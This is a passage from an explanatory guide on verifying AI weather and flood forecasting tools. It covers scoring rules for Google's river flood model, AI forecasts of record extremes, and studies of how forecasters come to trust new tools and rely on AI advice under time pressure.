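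The most serious objection concerns conditions outside the training data. Users of an AI weather model find out within days how well it did, but someone using an emulator to project the climate of 2080 has no such check. The relationships the emulator learned may also change as the planet warms. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of melting sea ice, which exposes darker water that absorbs more heat, a feedback that emulators do not explicitly represent. In their view, emulators therefore cannot yet generalise well enough to a changing climate.

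They recommend testing an emulator on its intended use, including, where possible, the practical consequences of its output. An engineer sizing a storm drain, for example, could put the emulator's rainfall and the physical model's rainfall through the same flood calculation and see whether both led to the same pipe size. If they did, the emulator would be a reasonable substitute for the physical model in that task. The pipe could still be too small, because an emulator that faithfully copies a physical model also copies its biases.

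## Checking the tool's record before it is needed

A duty forecaster with ten minutes left has no time to work out how good a tool is, so someone has to verify its past forecasts beforehand. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose the scoring rules, such as how close in time a forecast must be to the event to count as right. For Google's global river flood model, the main case here, changing the allowed time gap more than halved the score of the same forecasts.

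### Choosing what to score

For the hail desk, the procedure might look like this:

1. Choose the event that matters to the decision. "Hail at least 2.54 cm across somewhere in the county" has a yes-or-no answer that the desk can look up afterwards. "Severe weather" does not.
2. Choose the lead time. A good record a day ahead is weak evidence about forecasts for the next hour.
3. Decide how large a timing error is tolerable, and in which direction. Hail an hour before the forecast time catches people outdoors, while hail an hour after it mostly costs them patience.
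4. Choose the baseline, meaning whatever the desk would use without the tool. That could be older guidance, the forecasters' own record, or simply how often hail falls at that time of year.
5. Decide which extremes to score separately. They are so few that an overall average can look excellent even if the tool missed every one.
6. Score past forecasts, using only cases that the developers left out of the training data.

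It is best to write down the first five answers before looking at any results, because anyone who sets the rules afterwards can choose ones that favour the tool they prefer.

### Precision, recall and the Brier score

Take the hail detector from the earlier example of disuse, with its 9 hail days caught out of 10 and about 50 false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of events that had an alarm:

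precision = 9/(9 + 50) ≈ 0.15

recall = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is about 0.26. A tool can't get a high F1 by raising an alarm every day, because its precision would be 0.01 and its F1 about 0.02. Precision, recall and F1 all leave out quiet days without an alarm. Counting those days would make almost any tool look good on rare events. This detector is right on about 95% of days, and someone who never warned would be right on 99%. But F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a user with a low cost-loss ratio should look at precision and recall separately.

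Forecasts that give a probability need a different measure. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of hail scores 0.09 if hail falls and 0.49 if it doesn't. Here is an invented record of 100 evenings.

| Forecast chance of hail | Evenings | Evenings with hail | Observed frequency |
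|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The tool's Brier score is 0.174. Hail fell on 22 of the 100 evenings, and someone who knew only that rate and forecast 22% every time would have scored 0.172, which is slightly better. The tool's Brier skill score, its percentage improvement over this baseline, is about −1%.

A reliability diagram shows which of a tool's probabilities are off by plotting observed frequency against forecast probability. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. This tool has two points on the diagonal and one far below it, because hail followed only 40% of its 70% forecasts. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since if the true chance were 70%, 8 or fewer hail evenings out of 20 would occur only about once in 200 tries. A forecaster who reads every 70% as 40% lowers the Brier score to 0.156, 9% better than the baseline.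 She should test the correction on new evenings, since it is bound to look good on the ones that produced it. A tool with a poor score can therefore still be useful to someone who has learned its bias. Much of the argument about Google's flood model, and about AI forecasts of record heat, is about whether a score should assume that the user knows the tool's bias and corrects for it.

### Google's river model under two sets of rules

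*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested a Google model that predicts a river's daily flow up to seven days ahead. The model is a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Its inputs are catchment features, the past year's weather and a weather forecast. It doesn't use current river measurements, because most rivers have no gauge.

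In a strict test, the researchers split the records of 5,680 gauges so that the model making each prediction had been trained without data from that gauge or from any gauge within a year of the test period. This imitates an ungauged river fairly well. They compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a physics-based system that ECMWF runs for the European Union. GloFAS had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on some of the test rivers.

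The paper reports results by return period. A five-year flood is a flow the river reaches about once every five years on average. Google's model had a higher F1 than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for two-year floods, 60% for five-year floods and 49% for ten-year floods, where the two tied at another 27%. For floods up to the five-year level, its forecasts five days ahead were statistically no worse than GloFAS's nowcasts, which are estimates for the current day.

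Those scores depend on what counts as a hit. Nearing and colleagues counted one when the modelled flow and the observed flow each crossed its own threshold within two days of the other. Suppose a river reaches 1,000 cubic metres per second about once in five years, but the model underestimates the flow and reaches only 800 about once in five years. If the model predicts 850 for one day and the river rises to 1,050 the next, that counts as a hit, but it would be a miss if the model also had to reach 1,000.

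Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, rescored the model's nowcasts with both rules changed, holding the model to the observed threshold and requiring the modelled and observed flows to cross it on the same day. Requiring same-day timing lowered the median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to below 0.20, even with the original thresholds. Using observed thresholds also generally lowered the scores, except for one-year floods.

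For rarer floods they pooled all the rivers, because only about 260 of the 5,065 had a 100-year flood on record. The table gives Google's results for nowcasts, and forecasts for later days would presumably be less accurate.

| Flood | Recall, original rules | Precision, original rules | Recall, observed threshold and same day | Precision, observed threshold and same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 34% | 32% | about 6% | 7% |
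| 50-year | 21% | 21% | about 5% | 2% |
| 100-year | 14% | 17% | about 6% | 1% |

Li and colleagues describe their rescored results as rates of false positives and false negatives above 90%. Their false positive figure is the share of alarms that were false, whereas "false positive rate" usually means the share of quiet days that had an alarm. About 10,000 years of river records, or 3.65 million days, would contain a thousand ten-year floods. With a recall of 6% and a precision of 7%, the model would catch 60 of those floods and raise about 800 false alarms. That is a false alarm on roughly 0.02% of days, or one every 12 or 13 years on a typical river. False alarms would be rare, but most alarms would be false and the model would miss most of the big floods.

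Same-day scoring also counts some errors twice. If the model forecasts a flood for Tuesday and the flood comes on Wednesday, same-day scoring records a false alarm for Tuesday and a miss for Wednesday.

### Which rules are fairer

There is a reasonable case for giving the model its own threshold. Hydrologists sometimes do this to correct for a systematic bias, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows that the model runs 20% low can treat a forecast of 800 as a warning of 1,000 and lose nothing. An ungauged river has no observed threshold, so an alert there has to rest on what is unusual compared with the model's other output.

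Li and colleagues answer that confidence on ungauged rivers has to come from good results on gauged ones, where the real flow is available for comparison. They also point out that separate thresholds can mark a nearly perfect prediction as an error if the peak falls between the two. This requires a model that is accurate on that flood but not on others, since a model that was always accurate would have nearly the same threshold as the river. The two papers seem to measure different things. Separate thresholds test whether the model identifies when a river is unusually high, while observed thresholds test whether it predicts the right amount of water, which is what matters to an engineer whose embankment can hold back at most 1,000 cubic metres per second.

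The two-day window is harder to defend for operational users. Li and colleagues, who distinguish timing error from lead time, say that Nearing and colleagues give no reason for it. Two days' notice is valuable, but a nowcast that reports a flood two days after it came is useless, and the original rules could still count it as a hit. Requiring a same-day match may be too strict, though. The model works in daily averages, so an error of an hour or two can put a flood that crosses the threshold around midnight on the wrong date. On a large, slow river, a relief agency moving supplies might also accept an alarm a day early. It would be sensible to score the forecasts with several windows and treat early and late errors separately, so that users can pick the result that fits their river.

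The critique about extreme floods holds under either set of rules. The paper's title refers to extreme floods, but its return periods only go up to ten years, and recall for 100-year floods is only 14% even under the original rules. One possible defence is that humanitarian plans often start at lower flood levels, so once a warning is out, it matters less whether the flood is a 20-year or a 50-year event. Li and colleagues reply that some plans, including Zambia's, use a 20-year threshold, and that officials need to know the size of a flood to decide whom to evacuate.

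They also object to the baseline. Google's model still beat GloFAS under the new thresholds, but GloFAS is a global system that agencies often use to supplement local models. Beating it doesn't show that a flood centre should prefer Google's forecasts to those of its own forecasters or a model tuned to its rivers. A country with no local model or human forecasters may care only about the comparison with GloFAS.

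Nearing and colleagues gave feedback on a draft of the critique. They don't appear to have published a reply.

### Google's newer flood tools

Google has since replaced the model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2 with version 1 on more than 1,200 rivers. On rivers whose gauges supplied training data, version 2's forecasts for six days ahead scored about as well as version 1's nowcasts. On ungauged rivers, the gain in lead time was one day. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* gives the same two figures.

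But the measure behind them is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares predicted and measured flow on every day of the record. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the river's average. On ungauged rivers seven days ahead, the median rose from 0.37 to 0.48, and all of that gain came from adding forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Most rivers are not in flood on most days, so a model can improve on this measure without getting better at predicting floods. Adding GraphCast's forecasts might even have made flood predictions worse, because it also made the predicted flow vary less, and a smoother forecast tends to have lower peaks.

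In the public review of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, the referees Dai Yamazaki and Wenzhong Li both wrote that these measures give little information about flood peaks. Yamazaki added that the paper left out false alarms and missed events, among other things. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, two hydrologists in Vienna, pointed out that, unlike the 2024 paper, this one did not score floods by return period. Yamazaki also suspected that some rivers had been ungauged for version 1 but gauged for version 2, in which case part of the six-day gain would come from local data rather than a better model. As of November 2026, Google had not replied on the review page. Version 2 may well be better at predicting floods, but the published scores don't show it. Google has released the model's past simulations and forecasts, so a flood centre could check this for its own rivers.

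Flash floods are harder to score because they often happen far from any gauge. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google tool that forecasts whether an urban area will have a flash flood in the next 24 hours, on a grid of squares 20 km across. Google used a language model to extract the places and dates of past floods from news reports, then trained and tested the tool on those records. A correct alert therefore counts as false if no news report covered the flood. Google staff checked 100 alerts per continent by hand and found that many of the supposed false alarms were real floods, so the true precision is higher than the published figures. Google measured recall against a different list, an international database of disasters, so it is unwise to combine precision and recall into an F1 score.

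For comparison, Zlydenko and Cohen scored the US National Weather Service's flash flood warnings the same way and found a recall of 22% and a precision of 44%. Google's tool did about as well in many of the countries that flood most often. That is encouraging for places with no warning service, but similar scores don't make the tool as good as the NWS, because scoring by 20 km squares and whole days gives no credit for naming the right valley and hour. They also left out any country with fewer than ten recorded events. Many African countries have too few recorded events to score the tool with confidence, though they are among the places with the most to gain from it.

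### Weather with no precedent

Warning desks worry most about events larger than anything in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast (HRES). It covers every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind over land broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records alone, although one heatwave can account for thousands because each grid square is counted separately.

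Averaged over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew steadily the further the weather went past the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

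Selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would look accurate on record days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed it by also comparing HRES and a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a new record. HRES still performed better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The AI models give a single value, and their developers trained them to minimise the squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 37 °C or 43 °C, and the record is 41 °C. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 40 °C, so the model predicts no record despite an even chance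 of one. HRES, a single simulation of how the weather might develop, can land on either side of the record. Wessel and colleagues also found that on record days, the average of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble did much worse than HRES. Averaging can therefore produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, even without AI.

One proposal is to compare ensembles with ensembles. A test on land temperatures in 2022 compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational form of GenCast), with ECMWF's physics-based one. For forecasts three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's. Records occurred about 48% more often than ECMWF's ensemble implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities almost exactly matched how often they occurred. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble,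 compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction improved ECMWF's Brier score by 14%, but it was still worse than the AI ensembles' scores.

This result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues first used ECMWF's analysis, on which developers had also fine-tuned the AI models. It contains about 796,000 heat records for 2022, and the ERA5 reanalysis contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times ECMWF's ensemble beat them on records. Scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent test, the AI ensembles again did better, by 7–19%. But about half of the station records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. A duty forecaster facing possible record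 heat should probably prefer the AI ensemble, and should still allow for temperatures above its hottest member.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses past outcomes to convert each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, so a model isn't penalized for consistently underpredicting extremes. Scored this way, GraphCast and Fuxi were more informative than HRES about most extremes, including record-breaking ones. As with giving Google's river model its own flood threshold, the score reflects what a forecaster could get from the model after correcting it. Someone who reads the raw temperature forecast during a heatwave will still find it too low.

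For heat, the newer evidence favours AI ensembles, and Zhang and colleagues' warning applies mainly to single-value AI forecasts taken at face value. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented rain or tropical cyclones. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier studies with mixed results. AI models predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than HRES but had larger errors in cyclone strength than operational physics-based forecasts. They handled the 2021 North American winter storm well but not that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

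### What a good average score licenses

A good average score, earned under rules that fit the decision, justifies making a tool the default for ordinary cases and preferring it to the baseline it beat, but not relying on it equally everywhere. In Nearing and colleagues' results for five-year floods, Google's model had a mean F1 of 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific and 0.21 in South America. It tended to do better in small basins and worse in dry ones, where rivers rise and fall abruptly. The researchers used features like these to predict whether the model would do better or worse than its own average on a given river, and were right about 73% of the time. They were much less successful at predicting whether Google's model or GloFAS would do better. Where GloFAS was better, their method still chose Google's model 70% of the time.

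A flood centre can score the tool on its own river, but the river may have had too few large floods to give a reliable result. In 38 years of records, a river has seven or eight five-year floods. If the tool caught four out of eight, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The centre can get a more reliable estimate by pooling data from similar rivers nearby, or by scoring smaller floods and checking how quickly recall falls as floods get bigger. If recall falls from 60% for one-year floods to 30% for five-year floods, it is unlikely to be 60% for a 50-year flood.

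A low score doesn't always rule out relying on the tool either. Precision is the chance that an alarm is right, so a user can compare it directly with her cost-loss ratio. If precision is 7%, an alarm justifies a precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, such as sending someone to look at the river, but not one that costs 20%.

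## How forecasters learn whether a new tool can be trusted

A verification score describes how well a tool performs on average, but a forecaster has to decide about one storm. She needs to learn beforehand which storms the tool handles well and what its mistakes look like on her screen. Cains and colleagues interviewed 16 NWS forecasters as they examined a new AI tool for the first time, to study how this learning begins.

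### Sixteen forecasters and two new tools

The forecasters came from 16 offices and had between 1 and 29 years' experience at the NWS. Nine reviewed the storm-type tool and seven reviewed the hail tool, in online interviews of about an hour and a half between October 2021 and May 2022. Both tools were still experimental.

Before the interview, each forecaster thought of a recent storm that had been hard to forecast. With that storm in mind, they rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for getting to know a new tool and once for using it live.

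At least half of them rated the same seven features essential in both settings. Three concerned the tool's record: how well its forecasts have matched what happened, how that compares with other guidance, and the typical ways it goes wrong. The other four were the ability to compare the output with observations, interact with the display, know the input variables, and see the input values behind a particular output.

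For their own training, all the forecasters also considered it essential or useful to know why the tool works or fails, how it arrives at its output, and what data the developers trained it on. Most thought it essential to look at its predictions for past cases. For live use, most wanted to compare the tool with similar guidance for the same time and see how its forecast had changed from run to run, neither of which seemed important to them in training.

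They may have undervalued run-to-run changes there, since a forecaster can only find out how much a tool usually moves by watching it beforehand.

### What raised their trust

In the interview, the forecasters saw a slide of basic information and scored the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. (In Lee and See's terms, these scores measure trust.) The scores ranged from 2 to 8. Three of the seven people reviewing the hail tool declined to score it because they didn't know enough about it, and those who gave low scores gave a similar reason. People who gave middling scores said that the output looked realistic and matched their understanding of how storms behave. Some who gave 7 or more also said that the tool would fill a gap in their work.

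None of this was evidence of accuracy. A map can look realistic and still be wrong, and a tool can fill a gap badly, so the three who declined arguably gave the most sensible answer.

The forecasters then thought aloud as they read about six aspects of the tool and sorted each by how it affected their trust. Four aspects were the same for everyone, and two were specific to each tool.

| What they read about | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
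|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training of the model | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm-type tool) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a weather model it was not trained on (storm-type tool) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail tool) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail tool) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

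The published counts for training add up to 14, not 16. Final scores ranged from 3.5 to 9 out of 10, and most were at least 7. One forecaster raised their score from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further.

The verification results that reassured 14 forecasters were good. The hail tool, for example, had done about as well as the Storm Prediction Center, the national office that issues the official hail outlook. The study therefore shows that a good record can raise trust, but not that a bad one would lower it. Nearly everything the forecasters read about a tool raised their trust, including who had built it, so some of the increase may have come from spending an hour with the tool.

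Verification data may also not help forecasters judge a tool. The two forecasters who were unmoved by the data said they didn't have enough information to interpret the statistics. Another interpreted the hail results correctly but doubted that interpretation because guidance doesn't usually do so well on unlikely events. If an office gives its staff a Brier skill score without a worked example, some of them may not be able to use it.

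### A mental library of past performance

Higher scores did not mean the forecasters were ready to use the tools. They told Cains and colleagues that they learn a model by using it repeatedly, and one described an experienced forecaster's "catalog or library" of which models do better in which kinds of weather. Someone with such a library can correct a model in her head, as when the hail forecaster reads 70% as 40%. The library also makes her trust specific, in Lee and See's sense. One interviewee had gained confidence by running small studies of local summer storms.

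Cains and colleagues divide the process into three overlapping phases. A forecaster first learns about the tool and checks whether it makes sense. She then studies its verification and looks at past cases while off duty. Finally, she watches it during real weather and may start to use it.

*Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 duty forecasters between April 2024 and June 2025. Experience on shift was their most important source of knowledge about models, and they also considered discussion with colleagues essential. They wrote types of weather on sticky notes and placed them on a board according to how well the models forecast each type and how sure they were of that opinion. About 81% of the notes went in the confident half of the board, and 60% were negative.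 The forecasters tended to be more confident in their negative opinions than in their positive ones.

Many of these opinions matched documented weaknesses, such as forecasts that are too warm on the coldest winter nights. The forecasters were also fairly sure that models do badly on fog, though this is hard to verify systematically. Memory may exaggerate a model's faults, too, if one dramatic miss is more memorable than ten uneventful successes. One of the Norwegians wanted a way to look up, during a shift, how the models had performed in similar weather.

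A new tool also competes with other information for forecasters' attention. The NWS interviewees said they had far more information than they could look at, especially during dangerous weather. Some looked at a new product only after an event, to see whether it would have helped. One praised a Storm Prediction Center web page that puts many measurements in one place. Forecasters warmly welcomed the storm-type tool partly because they had nothing like it, whereas the hail tool resembled a product they already used. A tool that is slightly better than existing guidance may therefore go unused unless it replaces an existing product.

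### The effect of calling it AI

Developers sometimes suspect that forecasters hesitate to use AI tools because they are AI. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) tested this in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* by interviewing 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They told 17 of the forecasters that the tool under review used AI or machine learning. They gave the other 12 the same technical details but called the tool "new guidance", and told them only at the end that it was AI.

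The AI label did not hurt the tools' reception, and it made some forecasters more enthusiastic. But the group much preferred the term "machine learning", and only one of the 29 preferred "artificial intelligence". The forecasters worried about rare events with few training cases, about using a tool beyond the conditions it was trained for, and about AI replacing them.

Cains and colleagues had already interviewed 16 of the 29 forecasters, so this result does not independently confirm the earlier study. With groups of 17 and 12, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Some forecasters in the unlabelled group also recognised "convolutional neural network" as AI.

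A larger survey had similar results. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025), in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, surveyed 133 participants in the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed, an annual US exercise in which forecasters and researchers try out experimental products. Participants judged machine-learning products in much the same way as other guidance. Opinions differed more between groups, with operational forecasters, researchers and academics disagreeing about which factors matter most to a new product's success. Developers who test a tool only on their colleagues may therefore misjudge what forecasters on a warning desk will want.

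The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that people in Britain have less confidence in AI forecasts than in existing methods and consider the AI forecasts less accurate. A forecaster who is comfortable with an AI tool may still have to persuade people to act on a warning that relies on it.

### Understanding the tool or knowing its record

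Forecasters disagree about how much they need to know about a tool's workings. In interviews by Cains and colleagues, one forecaster would adopt a model as soon as it performed well and saw no need to know what was in it. Another thought it essential to know how a model is built. Several were in between. One wanted to know a tool's strengths and limitations but not necessarily its derivation, and another wanted the details at first but cared less about them after coming to trust the tool.

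The case for relying on a tool's track record is that it reflects every flaw in the design, including those nobody has noticed, as long as the test resembles the intended use. Relying on the record is also practical, because forecasters have no time to study how everything on their screens works.

Understanding how a tool was built helps forecasters judge whether that proviso holds. The storm-type tool's developers trained it on output from one weather model, then applied it to output from another. Its record with the first model may not carry over to the second, and a forecaster who didn't know about the switch would have no reason to worry. As the table shows, the switch lowered trust for only two of the nine forecasters and raised it for four, some of whom knew the second model well and thought the results made sense.

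Knowing the inputs also helps with a single forecast. One interviewee saw a high chance of a rotating storm in an unexpected place, behind the main line, and wanted to check the individual inputs to find out why. Another said that knowing the inputs would save rechecking the same quantities. It would also prevent double counting. If the hail tool already uses wind shear (the change of wind with height), strong shear on another chart is not independent support for the tool's 70%.

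Much of the disagreement is about what "understanding" covers. A forecaster can learn a tool's inputs and training data in a few minutes, and she can judge from them where its record may stop applying. Learning how a random forest combines its trees takes longer and helps her less in judging tonight's storm. The Testbed survey supports this emphasis, since Harrison and colleagues concluded that users need thorough training and products whose behaviour can be explained.

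A good record in similar conditions is probably enough for forecasters to trust a tool on common events. The record for rare events includes few cases, so background knowledge matters more. It still can't replace the record, because nobody could work out from the hail tool's design how often its 70% forecasts come true.

### From stated trust to actual forecasts

The interviews and the Testbed survey date from 2021 to 2023, before AI models became routine at large centres. They recorded what forecasters said about trust, and Cains and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may behave differently on a real shift.

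*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence about behaviour from a trial at the 2022 Testbed. Two groups were asked to forecast tornadoes, hail and damaging wind for single hours of the same afternoon. Both had output from an experimental physics-based ensemble, and one also had AI probabilities derived from it. Participants didn't choose their group, and over the week they worked both with and without the AI probabilities.

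NWS forecasters who had the AI guidance scored 20–25% higher for hail and wind than those who didn't, on a measure that combines precision and recall. They scored more than 50% higher for tornadoes, but there were too few tornadoes to put much weight on that result. The groups' confidence in their forecasts did not differ significantly, so a survey of confidence would have missed most of the improvement that the guidance seems to have produced.

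The AI group also looked at more products, which may explain some of the gain. Only an honour system kept the other group away from the AI output, and people who attend such events tend to be keen on new tools. The trial also can't show whether participants followed the AI at the right times, since nobody recorded what each person in the AI group would have forecast without it.

### Global AI models on trial

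More recent trials have tested AI models that forecast the whole atmosphere. McGovern (2025) summarises one from the 2024 Testbed in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*. Participants rated forecasts for seven days ahead from three AI models and from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based model. The GFS had the highest average rating, and participants preferred it on 11 of 20 days. GraphCast's rating was not significantly different from the GFS's, and the other two AI models were rated lower. Participants were impressed by the AI models but didn't consider them ready for operational use.

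By the following spring the ratings had changed. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, had participants rate models without seeing their names. Among models that started from the same US analysis, participants rated every AI model except Aurora above the GFS. They rated most of the AI models that started from ECMWF's analysis close to ECMWF's own physics-based model. GraphCast also captured weather patterns better when it started from ECMWF's analysis than from the US one, so a forecaster's experience with GraphCast may not carry over if her office changes the starting conditions. The change in ratings shows how quickly a verdict can go out of date, but it doesn't prove that the AI models had improved, because the two trials differed in their weather and in the models they included.

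Both trials also suggest that appearance affects ratings. In 2024, participants favoured the GFS more often than it came out ahead on objective scores. McGovern suggests this was probably because its maps contain more realistic detail. *WP-MIP* (2026), a WMO comparison of forecasting models, describes AI forecasts as highly accurate up to ten days ahead but unphysically smooth. A forecaster who judges by realism may therefore underrate them, but smoothing can also remove the strong winds she is looking for. Aurora, the model with low ratings in 2025, was much smoother than the others and often produced very weak winds.

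Germany's weather service gave its forecasters time to get to know AICON, an AI model, before they relied on it. *AICON* (2026) describes how they compared it with other models almost every day before it entered full operational use in March 2026. They mostly looked at forecasts for Germany and central Europe up to three days ahead, and found AICON about as good as ICON, the service's physics-based model. They also noticed that it tended to underpredict strong winds, handled rain along fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, and sometimes exaggerated the influence of mountains. The developers give no figures for this evaluation, but their own measurements confirmed the forecasters' impression that AICON's maps were smoother.

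A trial like this can reveal only the faults within its scope. The developers found that AICON produces spurious spots of heavy rain near coastlines, mainly in forecasts more than three days ahead. Forecasters who concentrated on the first three days would have had little chance to notice them.

AICON's forecasts were also more consistent from run to run than ICON's. The developers measured this with a "flip-flop index", which adds up the moves that take a forecast further from the eventual value. If successive runs predict winds of 30, 26, 29 and 25 knots and the final value is 24, only the move from 26 to 29 counts, so the index is 3. In the 2024 Testbed, though, the AI models were less consistent than the GFS, so forecasters have to learn how consistent each model is. *AICON* suggests that consistent forecasts may seem more trustworthy to users. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong,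 and a forecaster who mistakes consistency for accuracy may over-rely on them.

### Trying out a tool before the season

A hail desk could turn these findings into a plan that starts about a year before anyone relies on the tool.

1. Read the background. Note the tool's inputs, the years and regions in its training data, and any conditions that its verification leaves out. Record which weather model or analysis feeds it.
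2. Work through past cases that the developers kept out of the training data. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) offers a standard set of high-impact events, and the local archive can supply ordinary evenings. Choose the cases before looking at the tool's output. Developers like to show successes, as in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), which includes a record Gulf Coast snowfall that the AI model predicted ten days ahead. That shows what the model can do, but not how often it does it.
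3. Run the tool alongside existing guidance without acting on it. The Norwegian forecasters wanted at least 6–12 months of this, and a hail desk needs a full hail season. Each forecaster should write down her own judgement before looking at the tool, then log its forecast and the outcome. The log will show how often she was wrong when the tool was right, and the reverse.
4. Pool everyone's logs and sort them by type of storm. Small numbers call for caution even when they look good. If the tool makes no mistakes in 20 night-time storms, its true error rate in such storms could still be as high as 14%.
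5. Put the results on one page. It should list the storms for which the tool has done well or badly, what its 70% has meant in practice, and how much its forecasts usually move between runs.
6. Replay an old storm at live speed, with that page on the desk. If a check doesn't fit into ten minutes, drop it or find a faster way to do it.
7. When the developers update the tool or its inputs, run the same past cases again before the next shift relies on the old page.

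## Deciding with minutes to spare: what time pressure does to reliance

A forecaster who has spent a season learning a tool still has to use that knowledge in ten minutes, while watching other storms. Many researchers expect time pressure to make her rely on the tool more. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) are confident enough of this to use it to test a new measure of reliance. They reason that a good measure should give higher scores when people are in a hurry.

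There is some experimental evidence that people rely more on AI under time pressure, mainly when the AI's answer is the first one they see. The results are much less consistent on whether this extra reliance makes decisions worse, and under some conditions time pressure makes people follow the AI less.

### Why a hurried person should sometimes rely more

Time pressure makes people worse at a task, which changes how much they should rely on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured this with logic puzzles. Online participants treated a series of sick aliens, each with its own list of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to find the best medicine for each. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one that still worked scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60%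 of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70.

In the larger of their two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and some of them saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The timer turned red when it ran out, but nobody had to stop. People working without the AI scored 0.66 on average with no timer and 0.51 with one. They were therefore nearly as good as the AI without a timer but much worse with one, which gave people under time pressure far more reason to follow it. A rise in reliance under time pressure could be sensible, so it isn't by itself evidence of over-reliance.

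In older work on automation, time pressure instead corrected a tendency to rely too little on an aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which operators had a highly reliable aid. With plenty of time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did at least as well as the aid alone. In a related experiment by Rice and others, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task. Those under time pressure again depended more on the aid, which improved their performance only when the aid was reliable and worsened it otherwise.

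The same tendency appears in forecasting. Jung and Seiter (2021), cited by Padmakumar and colleagues, found that time pressure made online participants more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts. Whether that helps depends on how good the algorithm is. A hail desk that has verified its tool knows this, but most participants in these experiments did not know how good their algorithm was.

### Advice before or after a first answer

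Swaroop and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. They measured over-reliance as the share of bad recommendations (wrong or second-best) that a participant ended up agreeing with. Unlike the self-reliance rate, this measure includes people who were wrong from the start.

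The table gives the results of the larger experiment.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Bad advice followed, no timer | Bad advice followed, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

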